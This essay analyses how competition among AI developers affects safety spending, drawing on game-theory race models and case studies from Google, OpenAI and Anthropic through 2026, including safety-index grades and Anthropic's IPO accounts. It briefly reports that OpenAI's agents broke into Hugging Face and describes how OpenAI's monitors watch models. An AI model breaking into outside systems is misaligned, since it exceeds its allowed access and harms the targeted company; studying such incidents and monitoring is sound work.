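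Jensen and colleagues then modelled a subsidy that made compute cheaper for only one developer, as a government or a cloud company could provide. With a large enough subsidy, the chance of a disaster fell towards zero, because the rival could barely compete and the favoured developer could afford to spend on safety. But a modest subsidy often raised the danger. A subsidy can also raise the danger when the favoured developer is only somewhat more worried about disasters than its rival, because the rival spends less on safety to keep up. For example, if each developer has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, the chance that neither causes one is 81 percent. If the subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 95 percent but its rival's drops to 80 percent, the combined chance falls to 76 percent.

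This result is the strongest support in these models for extreme concentration, but it is also a reason not to assume that partial concentration helps. It assumes a fixed prize. Jensen and colleagues note that the result no longer strictly holds if the favoured developer also wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, since it might then spend its cheap compute on performance. Developers in the model also can't enter or leave the race, so it can't show whether a dominant firm would attract challengers.

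In the basic version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster by itself, so four developers that are each 90 percent safe avoid a disaster only 66 percent of the time. The equations allow any number of developers, but Jensen and colleagues analysed the case of two. They solved it by computer for many combinations of parameter values, so their claims are well-tested patterns, not proofs.

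### Not knowing a rival's strength

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the two competitors' scores, again capability minus safety, the first wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the constant 2.718 (rounded), not enmity, and m is decisiveness, or how reliably a lead results in a win. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99 percent chance when m is 10. Decisiveness is probably low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works and high when they are improving an existing one.

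More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because cutting corners made winning more certain. When competitors knew each other's strength, those far apart in capability competed less, and those close together cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighed the first only in very decisive races. In other races, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge, which reverses much of Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information.

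American physicists raced to build the atomic bomb in the mistaken belief that Germany might build one first. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's system can also cause a disaster. The more influence the loser has on safety, the more dangerous the race, partly because each competitor relies on the other to take some of the precautions. An extra developer could therefore add risk even if it had no hope of winning. But the researchers modelled two states, not companies, and did not work out what happens with three or more. Their results are more relevant to how evenly matched the leaders are than to how many there are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis of competing states, also finds that a laggard with little capability holds off on deploying a risky technology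 unless it catches up with the leader.

### When a rival's failure ruins you too

In ordinary investment, a cautious firm can let a rival try a risky technology first and, if the rival fails, learn from the failure without sharing the loss. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the case where the rival's failure harms both firms equally.

Two players each decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. A failure costs each player D, no matter who deployed. The one that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

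leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The term for ruin, (1 − π) × D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Suppose the prize is $300 billion, deployment costs $100 billion, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing.

| | Disaster costs each player $2 trillion | Disaster costs each player $4 trillion |
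|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −$260 billion | −$660 billion |
| Let the rival deploy | −$400 billion | −$800 billion |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first is $140 billion better than following in both columns, so doubling the cost of ruin does not deter either player. If a failure harmed only its maker, following would cost nothing and both players would wait. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. This range runs from $125 billion to $625 billion in the first column and extends to $1,125 billion in the second.

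A player that believes its system is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to hurry. If it puts the chance of a $2 trillion disaster at 20 percent with its own system and 30 percent with its rival's, winning is worth an extra $200 billion to it. This motive grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers most worried about catastrophe may be the most eager to lead.

Tan's result depends on comparing leading with following and leaving out the last row of the table, which is reasonable if the rival is certain to deploy. He contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who considered the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. So whether the prospect of catastrophe deters a developer depends on whether it believes others would hold back too.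 Askell and colleagues put this trust first on their list.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to have developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified system. To match what a planner counting both players' losses would choose, the deposit would have to be twice D. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, though a smaller deposit would still help. The second is to share the prize. With a $2 trillion disaster, guaranteeing the follower about 44 percent of the prize would be enough. Two firms that can each count on keeping nearly half the customers would therefore have less reason to rush than two firms competing for all of them.

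A single developer with no possible rival would choose only between deploying and not deploying. In the first column, it would wait until the prize reached $625 billion, while a planner would wait for $1,125 billion because it also counts the other player's losses. Monopoly therefore narrows the gap in this example but doesn't close it.

Tan solved the game for two players and said, without working it out, that the ruin term would also cancel with more players. He also argued that a leader could weigh the disaster again if it verified that its rival was years from deploying. Verification would not prevent a sprint once the rival got close, since a player about to lose everything may deploy an unfinished system first.

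## 2021 to 2026: Which AI developers pay for safety research

In 2021 Google had large profits from search advertising, weak rivals in search and one of the most advanced chatbots. If secure profits make a company patient about safety, Google is the obvious company to examine.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021 and kept it from the general public for the next year and a half. In January 2022, Google's researchers published a paper on using human ratings to train LaMDA to give fewer harmful or unfounded answers. That August, the company let small groups of people try restricted versions in an app.

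OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In February 2023, Google announced a competitor called Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to British and American users in March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

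Google may have delayed releasing LaMDA out of caution. LaMDA sometimes generated false statements, and Google, which answers billions of searches a day, had more to lose from a scandal than a start-up did. Its search income also meant that it didn't need the chatbot's revenue. In that case, the search business would have given Google a reason to avoid risks, as a valuable charter does for a bank. But the replacement effect could also explain the delay. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links does, so releasing LaMDA might have cost Google more in search revenue than the chatbot earned.

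The hurry in early 2023 fits both explanations, though other evidence could distinguish them. A company that is careful because its profits are secure becomes less careful when they are threatened, and a company protecting an old product has less to protect once a rival offers the replacement.

| Evidence | If Google was being cautious | If Google was protecting search |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviews of whether to release LaMDA | Objections about false or harmful answers | Objections about lost advertising |
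| Risky products that don't compete with search | Google holds them back too | Google releases them sooner |
| Work done during the delay | Aimed at the faults that blocked release | Little work on those faults |

The internal reviews would be the best evidence, but Google has not published them. The paper on LaMDA's training is some evidence that Google worked on the model's faults. Google also held back its text-to-image model, Imagen, when it announced the model in May 2022, citing the risk of misuse and biases in the training data. Image generation hardly competes with search advertising, so this case suggests that Google was being cautious rather than protecting its advertising business, though fear of embarrassment would have led to the same decision.

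A more recent case supports the same conclusion. HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that Google limited access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. By then several rivals offered strong chatbots, so the limit did little to protect Google's search business. But Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model in April, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies rely heavily on investors' money, so a developer can evidently hold back a model without profits like Google's.

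Google's restraint also did not keep the technology off the market. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the engineers behind LaMDA, left in 2021 and founded Character.ai, whose chatbots later led to the lawsuits over self-harm among teenagers. A dominant firm can delay its own product more easily than it can stop its engineers from leaving to build a similar one.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

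OpenAI had no comparable profits in July 2023, when it made the most specific public promise of safety funding by any developer up to then. It set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work (Fortune, 2024).

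Six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received this compute and got far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share of compute at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

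The promise was vague, which makes the shortfall hard to measure. One of Fortune's sources did not know whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and promised 20 of them, spread evenly over four years, the team should have received 5 units a year. That would be 5 percent of that year's compute if OpenAI used 100 units in the first year, but 1.7 percent if it used 300, which is within the range the New Yorker reported. The percentage alone therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests and the quarterly budget are stronger evidence, because they suggest that OpenAI never set the compute aside.

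Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved their Superalignment team and would fold it into broader research. The programme was planned for four years but lasted about ten months. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

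Superalignment was long-term safety research with no product at the end, which a company like OpenAI will struggle to sustain if the claim about secure profits is right. The outcome fits the claim but has other possible causes. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and a team whose leader has just lost a fight with the chief executive may have trouble getting chips at any company. OpenAI's managers may also have thought the work less promising than the team's leaders did.

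### Nine developers compared

Looking at more companies reduces the risk of mistaking one company's quarrels for an effect of its finances. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades nine developers twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged each company on 37 indicators in six areas, using the US scale from F (0) to A (4). The "existential safety" area is the closest to preventing shared catastrophe because it covers preparation for losing control of very capable AI.

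| Developer | Main source of money besides customers of its AI | Overall score and grade | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Investors | 2.28 (C) | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | 2.01 (C) | D | B- |
| Meta | Advertising profits | 1.32 (D+) | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Investors | 0.88 (D-) | F | D |
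| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's other businesses | 0.87 (D-) | F | D |
| xAI | Investors, then its owner SpaceX | 0.65 (F) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | 0.47 (F) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Investors | 0.33 (F) | F | D- |

Among the top four, the two developers that depend on investors scored higher than the two with large advertising profits. This is the opposite of what the claim implies, but four companies is a very small sample. If the source of money made no difference, the two that depend on investors would still take the top two places by chance one time in six.

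The comparison across all nine companies is even less conclusive. The three developers that belong to companies with large established businesses (Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud) have an average score of 1.40, and the other six average 1.21. Moving xAI into the first group, because SpaceX owns it, changes the averages to 1.21 and 1.32 and reverses the order, so the comparison supports neither side. Scores also differ far more among developers with similar funding than between the two groups. For example, Mistral and Anthropic both grew on investors' money, but Mistral scored lowest and Anthropic scored highest.

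Meta's record suggests that managers' choices matter more than secure funding. It rose from sixth to fourth place between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions while earning large advertising profits throughout. The institute also reports that Google DeepMind and Meta, despite their secure funding, weakened or dropped pledges to pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

Size might matter even if rent does not. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to Anthropic's proposals for AI legislation because they would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and start-ups can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks meant this as a criticism, but it also means that caution is cheaper for a large developer, which can spread the fixed costs over more output. The index supports this only weakly, since xAI runs some of the world's largest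 AI data centres but received a failing grade.

The scores measure companies' conduct, not their spending. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that explains its work well can outscore one that does more but discloses less. Part of the evidence comes from a questionnaire that companies fill in themselves. Five companies answered it for the first time in the winter 2025 edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). A score also doesn't certify how safely a company's models perform in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

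Counting papers measures research more directly. Delaney and Guest's 80 papers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their study shows that companies with and without secure profits publish safety research. However, it leaves out Meta and the smaller developers, and comparisons between companies also need to account for size. Suppose a large company with 6,000 researchers publishes 60 safety papers and a small one with 600 researchers publishes 30. The large company publishes twice as many papers that others can use, but the small one publishes five times as many per researcher. Total output matters more to a government that wants more safety methods, while output per researcher is a better test of how much a company is willing to give up for them.

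### Compute and staff in 2026

Figures for money, chips or people would be better still, but developers rarely give them. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he didn't give a number there.

OpenAI gave numbers, but they covered different things. In August 2024, after the superalignment team ended, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving safety "at least 20%" of its computing resources. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduces the post, in which he presented this as what the company had said in July 2023. The earlier promise covered only compute secured by then and was for research on controlling superintelligence. The new one covered "safety efforts across the entire company", which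 could include filtering harmful answers from ChatGPT.

In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported the compute overhead of a new system for monitoring OpenAI's models in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Unlike the two earlier 20 percent figures, this one measures extra compute as a share of what the monitored runs use. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity while it runs, and more capable AI agents investigate anything suspicious. If OpenAI used 100 units of compute before monitoring, 30 of them on monitored runs, monitoring would add 6 units, or just under 6 percent of the new total.

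Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training new models to safety work, according to HeadTopics.

| Date | Figure | Share of what | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 20 percent over four years | Compute secured by that date | Research on controlling superintelligence |
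| August 2024 | At least 20 percent | OpenAI's computing resources | Safety across the company |
| August 2026 | About 20 percent | Compute used by monitored runs | Watching models for misbehaviour |
| September 2026 | 5 to 10 percent | OpenAI's computing resources | Safety work, at the expense of training new models |

The September figure gives only the increase in safety work's share of compute. That share would now be 8 to 13 percent if it had been 3 percent before, and at least 25 to 30 percent if OpenAI had been keeping Altman's 2024 commitment. It is also unclear how much of the increase goes to monitoring, which is part of operating models carefully rather than research.

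OpenAI shifted the compute after its agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. This looks like what Cyert and March call problemistic search, in which a firm looks for solutions when a problem arises and stops once it is solved. If so, OpenAI may move the compute back once the incidents stop. A year without a serious incident would be a better test of its commitment than the months after one.

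Anthropic's figures count staff. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to work on security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that more than 100 others were to follow, including leaders of the teams that make models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the larger move as already complete. HeadTopics reports that Amodei called it a substantial fraction of the technical staff. A hundred people would be 10 percent of a technical staff of 1,000 but 4 percent of a staff of 2,500.

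The work is also research only in a loose sense. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Fixing them may prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but it adds little to knowledge of how to control one. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could reverse them as easily as OpenAI could reverse its own.

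The reassignment is harder to square with the claim that only rents can pay for safety. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic had sold shares to the public two weeks before, in the largest initial offering in history. Investors can evidently supply spare resources on a larger scale than Lewis's older sources on the limits of outside finance describe. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, even though it also delayed the next model. The price was recovering from a slide the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approved.

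More money may not buy much more safety research in the short run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the industry's alignment work was already running at maximum speed, according to HeadTopics. If he is right, the field is short of people and good ideas, and a richer company could mainly hire researchers away from other companies. But Pachocki was also defending his own company's work, and OpenAI's superalignment team had trouble getting chips, which shows that compute was once a limit there.

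### Rivalry for researchers

Competition for scarce researchers may encourage safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it has adopted. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He calls the result a "race to the top". A developer would then fund safety research partly as a benefit to its staff, much as companies in Cyert and March's theory pay their members more than the minimum needed to keep them.

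This incentive doesn't depend on rent, and it works best when several developers are hiring. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. If OpenAI had been the only developer, they could have gone to a university or a nonprofit, but neither would have had a comparable model for them to study.

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's own safety standards are too low, so rivals copy inadequate practices while racing harder. He also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want a job there, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of what researchers care about. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission,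 while thezvi thinks it does so only sometimes.

A company can also discourage the safety researchers it employs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of them, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three also warned that the dismissals were intimidating their former colleagues. Any such effect would not appear in a budget figure.

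Organisation charts also don't reliably show how many people work on safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Researchers may do the same work after such a merger, but outsiders can no longer count the safety team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

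## 2022 to 2026: How secure the leading AI developers' profits are

Anthropic and OpenAI moved people and chips to safety work in 2026 without anything like Google's profits from search. Selling AI might still bring a developer secure profits one day if rivals cannot easily take its customers, which depends largely on what it costs to enter and leave the market.

### Entry, exit and sunk costs

In *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that even a single seller may earn no rent. They imagined a market that newcomers can enter with the same technology and costs as the incumbent, and leave without losing money. If the incumbent charges more than its costs, a newcomer can undercut it, take a quick profit and leave when the incumbent responds. This threat keeps the incumbent's price near cost even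 if nobody enters.

Suppose only one airline flies between two small cities. The service costs $8 million a year, mostly for the aircraft, and passengers pay $10 million. A competitor could bring its own aircraft, charge slightly less, and earn almost $2 million a year until the first airline cut its fares. The competitor could then move its aircraft to another route.

Now suppose the newcomer also has to spend $1 million on local advertising. It cannot get this money back when it leaves, so economists call it a sunk cost. Entry pays only if

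yearly rent × years before the incumbent responds > sunk cost

If the incumbent can cut its fares within three months, the newcomer earns at most $500,000 before then, so it stays away and the incumbent keeps its $2 million a year. Airlines were an early favourite example of a contestable market, but later studies of American fares found that fares were usually lower on routes that more airlines flew, so the threat of entry alone was not enough to keep fares at competitive levels.

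Frontier AI has much larger sunk costs than an airline route. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A training run may take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, and the company warns that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A developer cannot recover the cost of a failed model by using it elsewhere, as an airline can by moving a plane to another route. By the reasoning of 1982, these costs should protect the firms already in the market.

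### The case for growing concentration

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also give reasons to expect fewer developers over time. They find large economies of scale in the general-purpose models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Suppose that keeping a model competitive costs $10 billion a year, and each customer pays $100 a year more than they cost to serve. A developer then needs 100 million customers to break even, so a market of 400 million has room for four developers. If that $10 billion cost doubles and the number of customers stays the same, there is room for only two. Korinek and Vipra also worry that an early lead could reinforce itself and tip the market toward the leader, and that companies active at several stages of production could favour their own models.

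Their paper also records how quickly rivals caught up with OpenAI in quality. In the first draft, from September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technical lead and most of the market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users compare two answers. The top model had only a 55 percent chance of beating the second in such a comparison, and a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place 17 months after its founding. But OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals.

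Newcomers like xAI spent billions that they could not recover if they left, because they hoped for much larger profits later. Having spent the money, they had a reason to stay. Suppose three developers have each spent $10 billion on similar models and can each serve customers for $2 billion a year. Each would rather accept $3 billion of revenue a year than leave, although the remaining $1 billion would take a decade to repay the training. Korinek and Vipra report that observers in 2024 thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs, the costs that rise with use. Sunk costs may keep out a newcomer that wants a quick profit, but they don't prevent a price war among firms that have already paid them.

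### How long a lead lasts

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a newer policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has figures to April 2026. It tracks what it calls the AI economic frontier, the models that offer the best performance for their price. For example, if model X scores 60 and costs $10 for a given amount of text, Y scores 50 and costs $2, and Z scores 45 and costs $3, then X and Y are on the frontier. Z isn't, because Y is both better and cheaper.

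Over three years, the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight, and developers stayed there only a few months at a time. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. But a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap, modest model, so far fewer than eight may be competing to offer the most capable one. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it, and expects the risks to competition to grow.

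Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a developer can earn money from a lead. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail closed models by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. No closed model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has kept the lead for long. The investment research company Morningstar calculates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in 2026.

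A lead still has value despite the four-month lag. At Vercel, a platform that sends software developers' requests to many different models, open-weight models handled more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers will pay much more for the best model in some kinds of work and use cheap models for the rest.

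Anthropic's sales may also show that a developer's growth slows when its models weaken relative to rivals'. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributed the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He expected a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to restore Anthropic's lead at least until OpenAI's next release. Some people blamed the summer season, and a single quarter is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

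### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendment of 2 November give the first full accounts of a company whose main business is selling frontier AI. The yearly figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the second- and third-quarter figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

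| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which cost much more than computing power under its long-term contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have earned about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but this is mostly an accounting entry. Anthropic had borrowed from investors who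 could take repayment in shares, so the recorded value of its debt grew as its shares became more valuable.

None of these figures measures rent, which depends on what Anthropic must spend to stay in business. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. After also subtracting partners' fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents, or almost $11 billion in total. That would be a very large rent if Anthropic could keep earning it without training new models, but more than 80 percent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

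If Anthropic stopped all research and the $11 billion halved every six months as customers left, it would collect about $22 billion in total, less than 2 percent of the roughly $1.5 trillion at which investors valued it in November. Most of its research spending is therefore a cost of staying in business, and little of the 66 cents is rent.

The 80 percent figure overstates the danger from rivals, since a customer who moves from one Claude model to the next is still Anthropic's customer. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning established customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But customers in a fast-growing market can spend more with every supplier at once. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, note that many customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time, and that five of them brought in about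 a quarter of revenue.

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that money went to safety research, because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

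Anthropic warns investors that differences between advanced models may narrow. According to TechCentral.ie, it also concedes that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. A company with secure profits would have less to fear from such a delay. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public. The warnings are weaker evidence than the sales figures, since a company has a legal reason to list whatever might go wrong.

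### Plenty of money without secure profits

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of 2026. Its November listing and a private share sale raised more than $107 billion, most of it for the company, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Few firms in any industry have had so much cash, and that money could pay for a great deal of safety research.

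Much of the money is already committed. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year of 30 September. A year of sales at the third quarter's pace would bring in $67.8 billion. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts but must pay for others whether or not it uses the chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments. Anthropic therefore has organizational slack for the next year or two, but keeping it after that depends on continued growth.

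Investors' estimates show how uncertain the later profits are. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion a month later. The shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, a value of $1.5 trillion requires a profit of $150 billion every year forever, or a smaller initial profit that keeps growing. A high share price reflects investors' hopes of large rents, which rivals may still compete away.

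The listing protected Anthropic's managers from shareholders but did not secure its profits. The company's seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, so shareholders who dislike slow research cannot easily replace the people who approve it. Like the takeover laws that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied, these rules shield managers from shareholders but do not stop customers from switching to a better product. The founders could give up revenue for safety, but the amount they lost would depend on what rivals offered.

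The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, recounts that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion that year, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. In October 2026 a source told Reuters that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) had reached $50 billion. OpenAI declined to comment. The company had also cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again. OpenAI could still earn high profits later, but its rapid growth and large losses in 2025 are not evidence that its profits are secure.

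### Chips and cloud, where profits last longer

Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion went to one supplier, Microsoft. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. Much of what customers pay for AI therefore goes to the companies that make chips and run data centres, which face much slower competition.

| Layer | Concentration | Profits | Time a rival needs to take sales |
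|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023 | Nvidia earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last fiscal year | Years, because chips take long to develop and customers build software around them |
| Cloud computing | Three companies had 74 percent in 2023 | Alphabet and Microsoft each earned more than $130 billion, across all their businesses | Years, because data centres are costly and some contracts run for a decade |
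| Models | A few large developers, with eight on the economic frontier | Anthropic about breaks even and OpenAI lost $20.92 billion in 2025 | Months |

The market shares come from the OECD, and the three suppliers' yearly profits come from Fortune (2026). Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, while Anthropic kept 8 cents in its best quarter. Nvidia's position is not permanent. Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD as well as Nvidia, which gives it some choice when it bargains. The 2023 market shares also don't show how far Nvidia's customers have since moved to chips of their own design.

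Chip makers' secure profits do little for safety research on models, since chip makers have little reason to pay for it. Nvidia also sells more chips when developers race than when they wait. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have mixed interests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that all three sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, and that Amazon and Google also own shares in it. All three can profit from Anthropic's growth even in years when Anthropic makes no profit.

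Developers with profits from another business can also make it harder for specialised developers to earn a profit. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta could give away its Llama models because its income comes from advertising. This cost Meta little and put pressure on companies that sold only models. If the price war continues, the frontier developers most likely to survive are those like Google and Meta, whose rents come from other businesses. Their security would then owe little to concentration in AI, and their records in the AI Safety Index give no reason to expect them to do more safety work.

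### Concentrated sales and insecure profits

In August 2026, Anthropic's share of spending through Vercel, a platform for software developers, was large enough on its own to put the sum of squared shares above 4,000, compared with 3,000 in the invented four-firm market led by A. A month later, Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20 percent. Vercel does not represent the whole market, but these figures show how a seller can have most of the sales without being free to hold its price.

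The claim that secure profits would pay for slow safety work therefore does not apply to the leading AI developers, where it should matter most, because their profits are not secure. They have money, but it comes from investors who expect them to stay ahead. It is hard to be patient with a four-year programme like OpenAI's superalignment work when most revenue comes from models less than six months old. Having few competitors also does not remove the pressure to hurry if those competitors have models of similar quality, like the matched firms in the inverted-U theory.

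This also limits what Anthropic's and OpenAI's conduct can show. If either company neglects safety research, defenders of the claim can reply that it never had secure profits, while critics can point out that any substantial safety research was done without them.

Allowing developers to merge would not by itself make their profits secure. If two leaders combined, the sum of squared market shares would rise sharply, but open-weight models would still be about four months behind and Google would still have its search income. Profits would be secure only if something kept those rivals from catching up, and a government that wanted to ensure this would have to restrict open-weight models or new entrants. Such a rule would protect the leaders whether or not they spent the extra profits on safety.

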